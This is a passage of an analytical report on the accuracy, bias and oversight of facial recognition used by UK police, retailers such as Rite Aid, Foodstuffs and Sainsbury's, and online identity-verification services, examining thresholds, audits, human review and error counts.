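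Wilding and Boffey date the reversal to "the following month", which could mean October 2024. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* summarises the account of the policing inspectorate, HMICFRS, in which the council told chief constables about the higher threshold in November 2024 and lowered it later that month. The two versions agree if the council ordered the higher threshold in October and announced it in November. That is probably what happened, but neither version dates the order.

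The council made both decisions, and it represents the forces that wanted the leads. The MP Dawn Butler pointed out in late 2024 that police can lower their thresholds without judicial oversight, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, didn't hear about the bias until late November 2025, about 14 months after police chiefs did. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls this disappointing, given the regulator's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies. By then, the ICO had been auditing forces' use of facial recognition for months without knowing about the bias in the main national system.

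The Home Office published the test results in December 2025. Its *Summary* lists what police had done in response, including reissuing training and guidance, but doesn't mention that they had raised the threshold and then lowered it again. Wilding and Boffey made the threshold changes public the following week.

The council's lead for the database defended the reversal in a statement carried by DESIblitz, saying the decision "was not taken lightly" and was meant to protect the public from people who could cause harm. The council was confident that its existing safeguards, meaning checks by trained people, protected the public from the bias. It therefore relied partly on human review to justify a setting that produced more false matches. Whether that was reasonable depends on how many true matches the higher threshold would have lost and how well the reviewers did their job.

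### What the lost leads were worth

The fall from 56 to 14 per cent doesn't show how many true matches police lost, because it counts searches that returned somebody, whether or not it was the right person. Two invented cases fit the figures equally well:

| In every 100 searches | Mostly false leads lost | Mostly true leads lost |
|---|---|---|
| Returned someone at the lower threshold | 56 | 56 |
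| Of those, included the right person | 12 | 50 |
| Returned someone at the higher threshold | 14 | 14 |
| Of those, included the right person | 11 | 13 |
| Right people lost | 1 | 37 |

In the first case, the higher threshold spared officers 41 useless leads but missed one suspect. In the second, it made the system useless. The council's documents quote the forces' complaint that a once effective tactic now "returned results of limited benefit". That would make sense in the second case, but officers could easily have had the same impression in the first, because they would have noticed searches returning nothing without knowing which of the missing leads were wrong.

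The laboratory results favour the first case. Raising Cognitec's threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 only reduced the share of people it found from 99 to 92 per cent. But the laboratory photographs were much better than most CCTV stills, and true matches score lower on poor images, so police may have lost a much larger share of true matches. The thresholds police used are also secret.

The council could have settled the question by repeating the searches from old cases at both thresholds, using cases in which police had confirmed the suspect's identity by other means. The sample would need to include suspects whom facial recognition had failed to find, because otherwise it would contain only the software's successes.

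There is still a reasonable case for the looser setting, because an investigator can discard a false lead but can't pick out a suspect who never appeared on the list. If checking leads takes little effort and is reliable, it makes sense to accept many false ones for a few more true ones.

### How the human check worked in practice

In November 2025 the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, commissioned HMICFRS to inspect the use of retrospective searches. The inspectors visited seven forces and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, and their report came out in November 2026. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight* describes the technology as valuable and proportionate when police use it appropriately. It gives results within seconds and has reduced the need to circulate people's pictures in media appeals.

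Investigators didn't always look for other evidence before acting on a match, and some didn't know that they had to. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits of a match, but less experienced ones, who were more likely to request searches, often didn't.

LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that the inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate action as a result. The safeguard therefore sometimes fails in practice, but how often is unclear because these accounts give neither the number of such cases nor the total that inspectors examined.

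Big Brother Watch, which campaigns against facial recognition, takes the findings as evidence that officers treat a "probability score" as proof. The score measures similarity, and an officer who mistakes it for a probability may be more inclined to skip the other enquiries.

At the same time, the Home Office published a survey of 779 Police National Database users. Nearly two thirds couldn't recall any training on facial recognition in the past year. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third were wrong or unsure about this.

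Only 13 per cent of eligible users took part, and they may have been more interested in the subject, or more unhappy with it, than the rest. Some may also have forgotten their training. But police had cited reissued training as their answer to the bias, and training that most users can't remember is a poor safeguard. The results may also overstate how well trained the police are as a whole, because most of the training is for people who operate the database, and the investigators who decide whether to make an arrest get less of it.

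### Bias and wrongful arrests

HMICFRS "couldn't establish with certainty" whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. According to police documents from November 2025, forces had not reported any wrongful arrests resulting from searches of the database. Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing* reports that Thames Valley Police has since acknowledged that bias in the technology may have led to the arrest of Alvi Choudhury.

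It is hard to prove that bias caused a particular arrest, because the software sometimes misidentifies people of every ethnicity. Evidence of bias would have to come from many cases. Police would need to know how many searches they made for people of each ethnicity, how many of those searches led to the arrest of the wrong person, and whether officers treated matches the same way regardless of ethnicity.

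If police kept the score of a false match, they could more easily find out whether the threshold reversal led to an arrest. A score between the two thresholds would mean that the higher setting would have kept that person off the list. Unless forces keep these records and check them, the absence of proven cases is weak evidence of safety.

Forces also could not clearly show that the searches had improved their performance. They made more than 300,000 requests a year. In the year to March 2026, two forces made over 25,000 each, while several made fewer than 1,000. In an earlier report, HMICFRS had urged police to use the technology more.

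### Who checked the checkers

National rules require each force to audit 1 per cent of its retrospective search records. LBC gives the following figures for England and Wales, which the inspectorate took from the National Police Chiefs' Council:

| State of the audit | Number |
|---|---|
| Force audited more than the required 1% | 10 |
| Force audited the correct number | 2 |
| Auditor couldn't access the database | 2 |
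| Force had no auditor | 7 |
| Force sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

These figures add up to 43, the number of regional forces in England and Wales, so each force probably appears once. Ten forces did more than the minimum, so the finding that only two audited "the correct number" understates compliance. Still, 31 couldn't show that they had done the audit.

A 1 per cent audit may also be too small. If officers act on an uncorroborated match after one search in 100, a force that makes 25,000 searches and audits 250 of them has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one such case. A force that makes 1,000 searches and audits ten has a 10 per cent chance. Smaller forces would need to audit a larger share of their searches to have the same chance.

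HMICFRS found that the database police searched also contained custody images that forces should have deleted under existing rules. A search could falsely match anyone in those images.

By August 2026 the ICO had published five audits of police facial recognition, covering South Wales and Gwent, Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester, with one of the Metropolitan Police to come. ICO's *Facial recognition in policing* reports that compliance was generally better for live recognition than for retrospective searches. Greater Manchester was rated "reasonable" for live use but "limited" for retrospective use, because it had no policy for using the national database and hadn't defined responsibilities. Forces accepted 93 of the 107 recommendations in full and the other 14 in part, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant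 with data regulations*.

Forces have been more careful with camera vans than with uploaded CCTV stills, perhaps because the vans attract public attention and protest while officers upload stills out of public view. The audits concern data protection rather than accuracy, so a force with "reasonable" compliance can document everything properly and still stop the wrong people.

### Ten false alerts in London

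Police use of live facial recognition has grown quickly. *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability* (Jacques, 2025) cites a count by the consultancy Leapwise Advisory of 613 deployments in England and Wales between 2015 and late September 2025, three quarters of them in 2024 and 2025. In total, the cameras had scanned 13.3 million faces.

POST reports that 10 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 facial recognition alerts in 2024–25 were false, or about one in 208. It also gives a false positive rate of 0.0003 per cent, which implies that the cameras scanned roughly 3.3 million faces.

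In Western Australia's trial, 3.1 per cent of alerts were wrong, more than six times the London share. Part of the gap arose because Western Australia's system mistook strangers for people on the list more often, between six and seven times per million scans compared with about three in London. The rest arose because London's cameras correctly recognised about three times as many listed people per million scans, so false alerts were a smaller share of its total.

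The correct alerts led to 962 arrests, fewer than half the number of alerts. The other stops may still have been worthwhile, since police can have good reasons to speak to someone without arresting them. But the 99.5 per cent success rate measures only the accuracy of the alerts, so it can't be used to judge whether the stops were worthwhile.

POST attributes these results to a threshold of 0.6. According to the force's annual report, quoted by Biometric Update, the force used a minimum of 0.6 and then 0.64 from July 2024. So 0.64 applied for most or all of 2024–25, depending on when the reporting year began. POST's figure probably comes from the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 test, which found that police could achieve equitable results at 0.6, according to Computer Weekly.

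The difference between thresholds of 0.6 and 0.64 matters to any force that wants to copy the Metropolitan Police's results. In the laboratory, the higher threshold produced fewer false alerts but also found fewer of the people on the watchlist.

South Wales Police also uses 0.64 and allows a lower setting only if the application gives a full rationale. Essex Police has used 55 on Corsight's scale since August 2024. That is probably looser than 0.64, since it produced false alerts in the laboratory about as often as 0.60 did on NEC's software.

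### Why Essex paused

Essex Police suspended its facial recognition deployments, although it had reported only one false alert in about 383,000 scans. The force had commissioned two independent studies of whether the algorithm might be biased, and their conclusions differed. It told Biometric Update that it had paused to work with Corsight on updating the software and to revise its policies and procedures.

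The force's record was excellent, but it couldn't settle the disagreement because it included only one false alert. When only one person is wrongly flagged, 100% of the errors fall within that person's ethnic group, whether or not the software is biased. A force needs many errors, or a controlled test, to compare groups.

The force's public statement that neither study found disproportionate misidentification can be true even if the studies disagree about bias, because false alerts aren't the only form of bias. Suppose 100 wanted people from each of two groups walk past a camera, and it recognises 90 from one group and 70 from the other. Even if it misidentifies nobody, a wanted person in the first group is more likely to be caught.

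If the software missed people on the list more often in one group than in another, the police would be enforcing the law more strictly against the group it missed less, and victims of people in the other group would get less protection. This would be a harm even if everyone the officers stopped was on the list. The National Physical Laboratory's test of Corsight's software is fairly reassuring about this kind of bias, since it found no significant difference between groups in how often the software missed people at a threshold of 55.

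Software that treats all groups equally can still lead police to stop one group more often than others if that group is over-represented on the watchlist. In *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), the ICO therefore asks forces to test routinely for bias in who is on their watchlists, as well as in the technology.

### People missing from the records

Brian Plastow, Scotland's biometrics commissioner, says police in England and Wales are "marking their own homework" when they claim high accuracy. But even a scrupulous force has no count of the matches its system missed.

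If the cameras in London found 79 per cent of the listed people who passed, as in the laboratory's test at a threshold of 0.64, then 2,067 correct alerts imply roughly 550 misses. About one scan in 1,300 would have been of somebody on the list. But the test conditions were favourable. If the cameras found only half of the listed people on ordinary streets, they missed 2,067, and about one scan in 800 was of somebody on the list. The published record would be the same in both cases, so the true base rate can't be calculated from it either.

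A force could measure misses directly by adding volunteers to its watchlist and sending them past the cameras during ordinary deployments, much as the laboratory did in London and Cardiff.

Some alerts also have no clear outcome. Biometric Update cites a report that a pilot in Croydon, south London, produced 19 alerts, which led officers to make nine arrests and to stop and question two other people. That leaves eight alerts unexplained. Officers may have recognised them as false, lost the person in the crowd or decided that a stop wasn't worthwhile. A force can't confidently count an alert as correct or false unless somebody has established who the person was.

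Counts of wrongful arrests leave out people officers stopped but didn't arrest. Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras misidentified, says officers held him for 30 minutes while he proved who he was. Mistakes can be even harder to see after a retrospective search, because a detective may question a man, accept his alibi and drop him from the investigation without recording that the software had picked the wrong face. Wilding and Boffey note nobody knows how many people police have questioned in this way.

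HMICFRS wants the National Police Chiefs' Council to decide by the end of 2027 what information forces must collect about retrospective searches. If forces must record every interview and stop that follows a match, along with the score and the outcome, police will be able to count the people they wrongly suspected but never arrested.

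## Regulators' investigations of face recognition in shops

When a shop acts on a match, its staff usually follow the customer around or ask them to leave. Arrests are rare, so these incidents leave even less of a record than police stops. Outsiders know about them mostly from regulators' investigations and customers' public complaints.

### Rite Aid: one face in 130 shops

Rite Aid, a US pharmacy chain, used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 without telling customers. In December 2023 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, simultaneously sued the company and announced a settlement, so its allegations never went to trial. Steve Alder reported in the HIPAA Journal that Rite Aid said it fundamentally disagreed with the allegations and had only run a pilot in a limited number of shops.

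According to the FTC, Rite Aid employees uploaded pictures of people who, the company claimed, had committed or attempted a crime in one of its shops. Many pictures were of poor quality, and some were CCTV screenshots or photos from employees' phones. A supplier had warned that an enrolment was useless without a good photograph, and Rite Aid regularly broke its own image standards. It told security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the watchlist grew to tens of thousands of people.

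When the software found a match, Rite Aid employees got an alert on a company phone. For most entries the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. It is unclear from the FTC's summary of its complaint whether employees also saw a similarity score. A score would have been little use to them, because Rite Aid didn't track how often its alerts were right and its first supplier had expressly refused to guarantee the product's accuracy.

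In one five-day period, the system raised over 900 alerts for the same picture in more than 130 shops, from New York to Seattle. Each shop had about seven of these alerts on average, so an employee who saw only those might not have noticed anything odd. Head office could have found the fault by counting alerts per picture. Another picture, uploaded by staff in the Bronx in May 2020, set off over 1,000 alerts within a few months, nearly 5 per cent of the chain's total. Almost all came from around Los Angeles.

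Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition*, a law firm's summary of the case, describes how Rite Aid's software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. Another false match led employees to stop and search an 11-year-old girl.

An alert had consequences only if a Rite Aid employee acted on it, but the employee's job was to carry out an instruction, and the training barely mentioned that alerts could be wrong. Rite Aid later switched to software that let employees report a "bad match" and told them to do so, but the FTC says the company did nothing to make sure they did.

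Rite Aid's software was more likely to raise false alerts in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group, according to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*. *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium*, from the US privacy group EPIC, adds that Rite Aid used the system disproportionately in neighbourhoods where the largest group wasn't white. Many customers in these neighbourhoods were therefore more likely both to pass a camera and to set off a false alert when they did.

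The settlement bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years and requires it to delete the pictures and any algorithms derived from them. If it uses an automated biometric security system after that, it must first have good evidence that the system is accurate, then keep testing it and shut it down if it has reason to believe that errors are putting customers at risk. It must also tell people in writing when it adds them to a watchlist or acts against them, and give them a way to complain. Complaints could reveal mistakes that no accuracy test would find, because a wrongly listed customer may know facts that the company doesn't.

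### Two checkers in New Zealand

Retailers have serious reasons to want to know when certain people come back, as do employees whom those people have threatened. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) covers a New Zealand group of more than 300 shops, which recorded 7,257 harmful events in 2025, including assaults, threats and robberies. That was 5.9 per cent more than the year before, though better reporting may explain some of the increase. Repeat offenders committed 47 per cent of the retail crime recorded between 2023 and 2025. Police have told the shops that they don't attend thefts under $1,000, and a guard who would recognise an offender may be off shift or have left the job.

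The company ran a trial in 25 supermarkets from 8 February to 7 September 2024, while New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner monitored it. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced* lists several safeguards: each shop kept its own watchlist, staff couldn't add anyone under 18, and two trained employees had to verify each alert. The cameras scanned nearly 226 million faces, including repeat scans of the same people, and raised 1,742 alerts, of which 1,208 were confirmed matches.

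During the trial the company raised the threshold from 90 to 92.5 per cent, and it has since risen to 93. The commissioner describes the threshold as the "likelihood of the images matching", and the company calls it an "accuracy level". The trial results suggest that both descriptions are wrong. If every alert had at least a 90 per cent chance of being right, no more than about 174 of the 1,742 alerts should have been wrong, but 534 were unconfirmed. Some of those may have been correct matches that staff never resolved, but about 360 of them would have to be correct for the results to fit either description.

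Foodstuffs raised the match threshold in its New Zealand trial after two harmful misidentifications, and no more harmful ones followed, according to Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*. With only two cases before the increase, the absence of later ones could easily be luck.

In a widely reported case, a shop in Rotorua misidentified a Māori woman and banned her even though she showed identification. The company at first counted this as the only misidentification, and listed separately four customers whose identity it had "established after we spoke to them". In *Foodstuffs North Island’s facial recognition trial*, Consumer NZ objected that those four were mistakes too. It also said the company should compare the number of mistakes with the number of people approached, not the number of alerts, since staff approached only about half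 of the people flagged.

The final evaluation, by the analytics firm Scarlatti, found that staff had wrongly approached people nine times and had asked the person to leave in two of those cases. The commissioner's inquiry estimated that the verification process had failed up to 13 times. The campaigner Mary Sagen points out in *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* that the inquiry also found 104 cases in which the notes didn't make clear whether the match was right, whether staff had approached the person, or both.

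| Way of counting | Mistakes | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's first count | 1 | 1,747 alerts | 1 in 1,747 |
| Consumer NZ | 5 | about 875 approaches | 1 in 175 |
| Scarlatti's evaluation | 9 | about 870 approaches | 1 in 97 |
| Failed checks in the inquiry | up to 13 | about 870 approaches | 1 in 67 |
| Failed checks and all unclear cases | 117 | about 870 approaches | 1 in 7 |

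The last row is a worst case, and the true rate is probably much closer to Scarlatti's. But because the notes were poor, estimates of the rate that matters most to an innocent shopper still range more than tenfold.

The two-person check probably prevented many wrong approaches. If most of the 534 unconfirmed alerts were false, and staff approached only nine of those people, they caught about 98 per cent of the false alerts, a higher share than the volunteers in the American laboratory study caught. The staff could look through CCTV footage, whereas the volunteers had only two photographs. But nobody knows how many correct matches the staff rejected. Foodstuffs North Island's *Facial recognition trial reduces harm by 16%, justifies use* attributes all nine failures to "a failure in the human process", but that doesn't mean the software was right.

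### How much harm the trial prevented

Scarlatti estimated that facial recognition had cut serious harmful behaviour in the trial shops by 16 per cent, or around 100 events. It attributed about half of this reduction to staff approaching repeat offenders and the rest to deterrence. On these estimates, staff made roughly 17 approaches for each event that an approach prevented.

Consumer NZ doubted an early claim of 130 incidents avoided, because the company had reported only 130 incidents of assault or abuse across all its North Island shops in an earlier six-month period. The objection is reasonable, but the claim may have used a broader definition of harm. If 100 fewer events is a 16 per cent reduction, the 25 shops would otherwise have had about 625. At the rate of harmful events recorded in 2025, 25 average shops would have about 350 in seven months, so the estimate is believable if the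 trial shops had considerably more harmful events than average.

According to Sagen, who cites the inquiry report, shops without the technology lost enthusiasm for the trial and supplied poorer data. The evaluation then became a non-random comparison of changes in outcomes over time, which makes it harder than in a randomised trial to separate the effect of the cameras from other changes. Foodstuffs also paid for the evaluation. The company later estimated reductions of 13 per cent in serious harm and 23 per cent in shoplifting for the period up to July 2026. Its accounts of the results give no margin of error for either period, so readers can't tell whether the data are also consistent with a very small effect.

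A moderate benefit seems likely, and the commissioner concluded that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. But the evaluator judged that facial recognition most likely increased the chance of a false approach, simply because staff approached more people. The trial collected no data on the ethnicity of the people misidentified, so it can't show how that risk varied by ethnicity. Warner's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* reports that the commissioner's Māori Reference Panel opposed any use of the technology in supermarkets, partly because people need supermarkets for essentials.

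### Bunnings: when a shop may scan everyone

Australia's regulator was at first much stricter than New Zealand's. In November 2024 its Privacy Commissioner found that Bunnings, a hardware chain, had broken privacy law by scanning customers in 62 shops between 2018 and 2021. The New Zealand inquiry accepted the brief capture of every customer's face because the system soon deleted those that didn't match. The Australian commissioner considered this neither necessary nor proportionate, and held that Bunnings needed customers' consent.

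On 4 February 2026 the Administrative Review Tribunal partly overturned that decision. It ruled that Bunnings could scan faces without consent because the company had evidence of repeated violence, threats and serious theft, according to Gadens' *Facial recognition technology on trial*. It upheld the findings that Bunnings hadn't properly told customers about the scanning and hadn't carried out a formal, documented risk assessment. The commissioner decided not to appeal, according to the OAIC's *Privacy Commissioner statement on Administrative Review Tribunal’s Bunnings decision*.

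The regulator says the Bunnings ruling confirms a "high bar" for the technology. Vladimirova, in *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all*, fears it will make facial recognition common in shops. Both could be right, since many large retailers may be able to produce similar evidence of violence. That evidence can justify looking for repeat offenders, but it doesn't show that staff confront the right people.

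### The right match and the wrong customer

The British supermarket Sainsbury's is introducing Facewatch's facial recognition to 200 shops. IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's Facial Recognition Failure* reports that two managers at the East Dulwich branch in London told Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, that they couldn't serve him because of an earlier incident. He had already scanned his shopping and loyalty card. He left his trolley behind, and about five minutes later a friend came in and paid for the same items.

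Sainsbury's and Facewatch say the software correctly recognised somebody else and that staff approached the wrong man. Something similar had happened to Warren Rajah at the Elephant and Castle branch, where another person in the shop had triggered the alert.

The companies claim that the software is 99.98 per cent accurate. Even if that is the share of alerts that are correct, it doesn't count cases in which staff approach the wrong customer after a correct alert. Suppose the system raises 10,000 alerts, two of them false, and staff approach the wrong customer after one in every 200 correct alerts. They would confront about 50 innocent people because of their own mistakes and at most two because of the software's. Halving the staff's mistakes would therefore spare about 25 people, compared with at most one from halving the software's.

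After the system issues an alert, a manager has to recognise the person in the shop. Alerts can stay visible on staff devices for up to an hour, by which time the person may have taken off a coat or left. The experiments on matching strangers' faces suggest that managers will sometimes choose the wrong customer, especially from a small or blurred picture. Raising the threshold would reduce these mistakes only by producing fewer alerts. Showing alerts for less time, or requiring a second employee to compare the picture with the customer before anyone speaks to them, would address the mistakes more directly.

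Arnold's account also casts some doubt on the companies' explanation. As he left, he saw an alert on an overhead monitor with a red circle around his face. The software may have matched him to the watchlist, or the screen may have been marking him for some other reason. The companies could settle this by giving an independent investigator the original alert, with its time, both pictures and the score. Foodstuffs' system deletes the customer's picture at midnight, which protects privacy but also destroys the best evidence of how a mistake happened.

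### Who answers for it

When TechRadar asked who is liable for an error, Facewatch said that it takes responsibility for its technology and processes, that retailers are responsible for how their staff treat customers, and that legal liability depends on the facts (*‘Shaking from head to toe’*). This division leaves responsibility unclear when both the system and the staff contribute to an error. If a manager approaches the wrong customer 40 minutes after an alert, the manager has made a mistake, but whoever let alerts stay on the screen for an hour made that mistake more likely.

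Sainsbury's apologised to Arnold, turned the system off at East Dulwich and retrained the staff there. The company treated the fault as local, although Rajah's case happened at another branch. Fraser Sampson argues that the errors are always human, which fits the companies' account of both cases. But a mistake that recurs in different shops is a reason to change the procedure as well as the training.

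Other customers don't know which kind of mistake they suffered. TechRadar reports that staff stopped one woman because the system had identified people walking in behind her. It also reports that a Budgens shop accused another woman of stealing "loads of meat" the previous week, though she and her husband hadn't been there for months. People can find out more by formally requesting the data a company holds about them, but this is slow and requires them to hand over more personal information.

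Facewatch replies that its system works in thousands of shops every day and that campaigners present exceptional incidents as typical. Press reports can't show how common the mistakes are, so the company may be right. Facewatch and its customers could support the claim by publishing the numbers of alerts, approaches and people wrongly approached.

### An accusation that the software can't check

Even if the software and the staff both identify the right person, the watchlist entry may be wrong. Suppose a guard thinks he sees a woman hide a bottle of wine in her bag and adds her picture to the list, but she had paid for it at another till. When she comes back, the software recognises her with a very high score, and two careful employees agree that she is the woman in the picture. A higher threshold would not correct the guard's mistake, because it would only make them more certain of who she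 is.

If one alert in 20 refers to someone who did nothing wrong, only about 95 per cent of alerts point to an offender, even if 99.98 per cent of matches are right. Accuracy tests can't detect the other 5 per cent because they count them as correct matches. Some of the 1,208 confirmed matches in New Zealand could be alerts of this kind.

Shops can argue that they should be able to list people without waiting for a conviction, because if police don't attend small thefts, a list of convicted thieves would leave out many of the people staff have caught. Shops could also ban people before facial recognition existed, but a guard might forget a suspect or change jobs. Foodstuffs can keep an offender's entry for up to two years, and Rite Aid's picture from the Bronx set off alerts on the other side of the country.

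The entry can also influence the next reviewer. Rite Aid and Foodstuffs stored a description of the alleged behaviour with each picture, and Stewart and Kukucka found that incriminating details can make two faces look more alike. Staff need to know whether someone has been violent before they approach him, but they could compare the faces first and then read the description.

Foodstuffs has better controls on its watchlists than Rite Aid had. Two employees must confirm that there is evidence for each new entry and that the picture is good, and the shops review entries every three months and remove those that cause too many false alerts. These controls should catch a picture like the one that set off 900 alerts at Rite Aid, but they are less likely to catch a false accusation against someone whom the camera recognises correctly, unless that person objects. To ask for removal, they must email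 the date and time of the incident and an account of what happened, which is difficult if they don't know what the shop thinks they did.

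## Identity and age checks that admit or refuse people automatically

Unlike people on a shop's watchlist, people using a boarding gate or a banking app want the software to recognise them, and often no employee looks at the result. Nearly all these users are who they say they are, so the usual mistake is to refuse someone who should have been accepted.

### From the camera to the locked account

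*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) describes how a typical online check works. The applicant photographs an identity document, such as a driving licence, and takes a selfie. The software checks that both pictures are usable, looks for signs of forgery in the document and compares the selfie with the photograph on it. It also runs a liveness check, which is meant to tell a real person from a printed photograph or a video. A failure at any step can lead to the applicant being refused, so even an excellent matching algorithm doesn't guarantee a good service.

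Someone who fails can usually try again. If genuine applicants had a 1 per cent chance of failing each attempt, and the attempts were independent, only one in a million would fail three times in a row. But an applicant whose licence photograph is nine years old will probably fail again for the same reason. Retries mostly help with accidents, such as a blurred picture. They also give an impostor more chances, so many systems lock the account after a set number of failures. The applicant then needs a fallback way to get the same service, such as a video call or a staffed desk.

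Operators have more reason to notice wrongful acceptances than wrongful refusals. The loss appears in the accounts when a fraudster gets through, but when a rightful applicant gives up, the operator's records may look the same as if a fraudster had given up. A bank that wrongly refuses someone loses a customer, while a benefits agency saves the money it would have paid her. An operator that adjusts its threshold only in response to known losses will therefore tend to make it too strict.

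### Boarding gates

Airports have some of the best conditions for face recognition, because passengers look at a fixed camera and border officers took the stored photographs. Grother and colleagues simulated 567 flights, each with 420 passengers, using real photographs from US border crossings. They set the threshold so that one search in 3,333 for somebody not on the flight would return a match. The next table shows how often three of the algorithms failed to match rightful passengers on a single try.

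| Algorithm | Missed, one stored photo each | Flights with no misses | Missed, about six stored photos each | Flights with no misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visionlabs, 2021 | 0.13% | 428 | 0.02% | 545 |
| Idemia, 2021 | 0.15% | 422 | 0.02% | 536 |
| NEC, 2018 | 1.29% | 66 | 0.99% | 111 |

The newer algorithms were much more accurate when the database held more photographs of each passenger, and their accuracy fell only modestly as the number of people in it grew. With a database of 42,000 people, as at a central airport checkpoint, Idemia's algorithm failed to recognise 0.49 per cent of passengers. That would be about 200 people if everyone in the database went through, so the checkpoint would need more than one member of staff to help them.

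Many of the algorithms failed to recognize women somewhat more often than men, though the gap was small or absent for the most accurate ones. Grother and colleagues expect second attempts to remove much of the remaining gap.

They also write that this threshold implies a false match about once every eight flights. That would be true only if none of the people trying to board were booked on the flight, because the rate applies to people who aren't in the database. Impostors are rare, so false matches at the gate should be much less frequent than that.

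The gate will refuse a passenger if the border agency has no stored photograph of her, as may happen on a first visit, because no algorithm can match a face without a photograph to compare it with. The simulations couldn't reproduce the cameras and lighting at particular gates, so real failure rates may be higher or lower. But with staff nearby to check passports, even a rate of several per cent would cause queues rather than serious harm.

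### Proving who you are from home

Online checks fail far more often. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs shared services for the US government, recruited 3,991 people between August 2023 and April 2024 to try five commercial products on their own phones. The researchers excluded suspected fraud, so every refusal in the results should be a mistake. They gave the products code names.

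| Product | Genuine users refused | Margin for differences between groups | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | ±4.5 points | none |
| Badger | 14.3% | ±7.9 points | none |
| Wombat | 14.6% | ±4.9 points | Asian American and Pacific Islander users, refused less often |
| Dingo | 15.8% | ±5.5 points | Black users and users with darker skin, refused more often |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | ±8.2 points | none |

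The best product refused one genuine user in ten, roughly 80 times the rate of the best algorithm in the boarding simulations. The boarding figure covers only face matching, while the GSA's also covers the document, liveness and picture quality checks. It isn't clear which step caused most of these refusals, and the GSA listed that as a question for further analysis, along with whether people with newer or more expensive phones do better.

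Fatima and colleagues call a product equitable if every group's refusal rate falls within a margin. They calculated the margin by repeatedly drawing random samples from their participants and recording how far any group's rate strayed by chance. This protects a vendor from blame for random variation, but calling a product equitable on this basis overstates what the test shows. Hedgehog refused more than half of all genuine users, yet every group stayed within its margin. Marmot could have refused 6 per cent of one group and 15 per cent of another and still passed.

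The margin is wider for small groups, and the group with the darkest skin had only 576 participants. Three other products came close to the upper limit for this group without crossing it. Together with Dingo's result, their results make a general problem with darker skin more likely than any one result suggests. The four results are weaker evidence than four separate studies would be, because the same people used the same phones each time.

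The GSA had already reported in 2022 that major commercial products falsely rejected African Americans at disproportionately high rates, and it declined to use face recognition until this was fixed, according to Biometric Update's *GSA finds ‘bias’ in facial recognition errors, plans tests but no deployment*.

Real applicants might do better than the participants, who weren't told whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again. They might also do worse, because the results leave out everyone who abandoned the study partway through, some of them for technical reasons. The published results also don't show how well the products caught fraud, so a low refusal rate could just mean that a product misses it. The study's privacy assessment names six companies, including Socure, Jumio and LexisNexis, according to Nextgov's *GSA testing finds variations in the accuracy of digital ID verification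 tech* (2024), but an agency choosing between them can't tell from the published results which one to avoid.

### What NIST's limits allow

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set these limits for companies that check identities for US government services:

| Check | Limit |
|---|---|
| One-to-one face comparison, false match rate | 1 in 10,000 |
| One-to-one face comparison, false non-match rate | 1 in 100 |
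| Search for people already enrolled, false positive identification rate | 1 in 1,000 |
| Genuine documents rejected | 1 in 10 |
| Fraudulent documents accepted | 1 in 10 |
| Fake faces accepted by the liveness check | fewer than 7 in 100 |

The limits for documents are much looser than those for faces. If a service barely met both limits, and the errors were independent, it would accept 90 per cent of genuine documents and then match 99 per cent of their owners. About 11 per cent of genuine applicants would fail, before counting any liveness failures. Marmot's 10.5 per cent therefore doesn't prove that it broke the limits, and a vendor that advertises a compliant face matcher hasn't shown that its service accepts 99 per cent of genuine applicants.

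The false match limit also protects against only one kind of fraud, in which a thief uses a stolen licence and hopes to resemble its owner. A forger who puts his own photograph on a false licence will match it, so only the document check can stop him.

NIST doesn't allow any group's error rate to be more than 25 per cent worse than the rate for the whole population. If 1 per cent of all users fail the face comparison, no more than 1.25 per cent of any group may fail it. NIST also requires one fixed threshold, because it considers separate thresholds for each group infeasible. The 25 per cent rule is stricter than the GSA study's test of equity, but enforcing it takes a lot of data. With 576 people and a failure rate of 1 per cent, a tester would expect about six failures, and one or two more or fewer could easily be due to chance. To distinguish 1.25 per cent from 1 per cent with any confidence,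 the tester would need around 8,000 people in the group.

NIST's guidelines require a person to be involved in only one of these refusals. If a search suggests that an applicant has already enrolled under another name, the company must have someone check the result before turning her away, since she may have a twin. With ten million applicants, a rate of one in 1,000 would mean up to 10,000 false suspicions of this kind. If the software fails to match her with her own licence, NIST only recommends that the company offer her access to a trained person. The company must have an easy-to-find way to deal with complaints, but the guidelines don't set a deadline for an answer.

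### Benefits, bank accounts and loans

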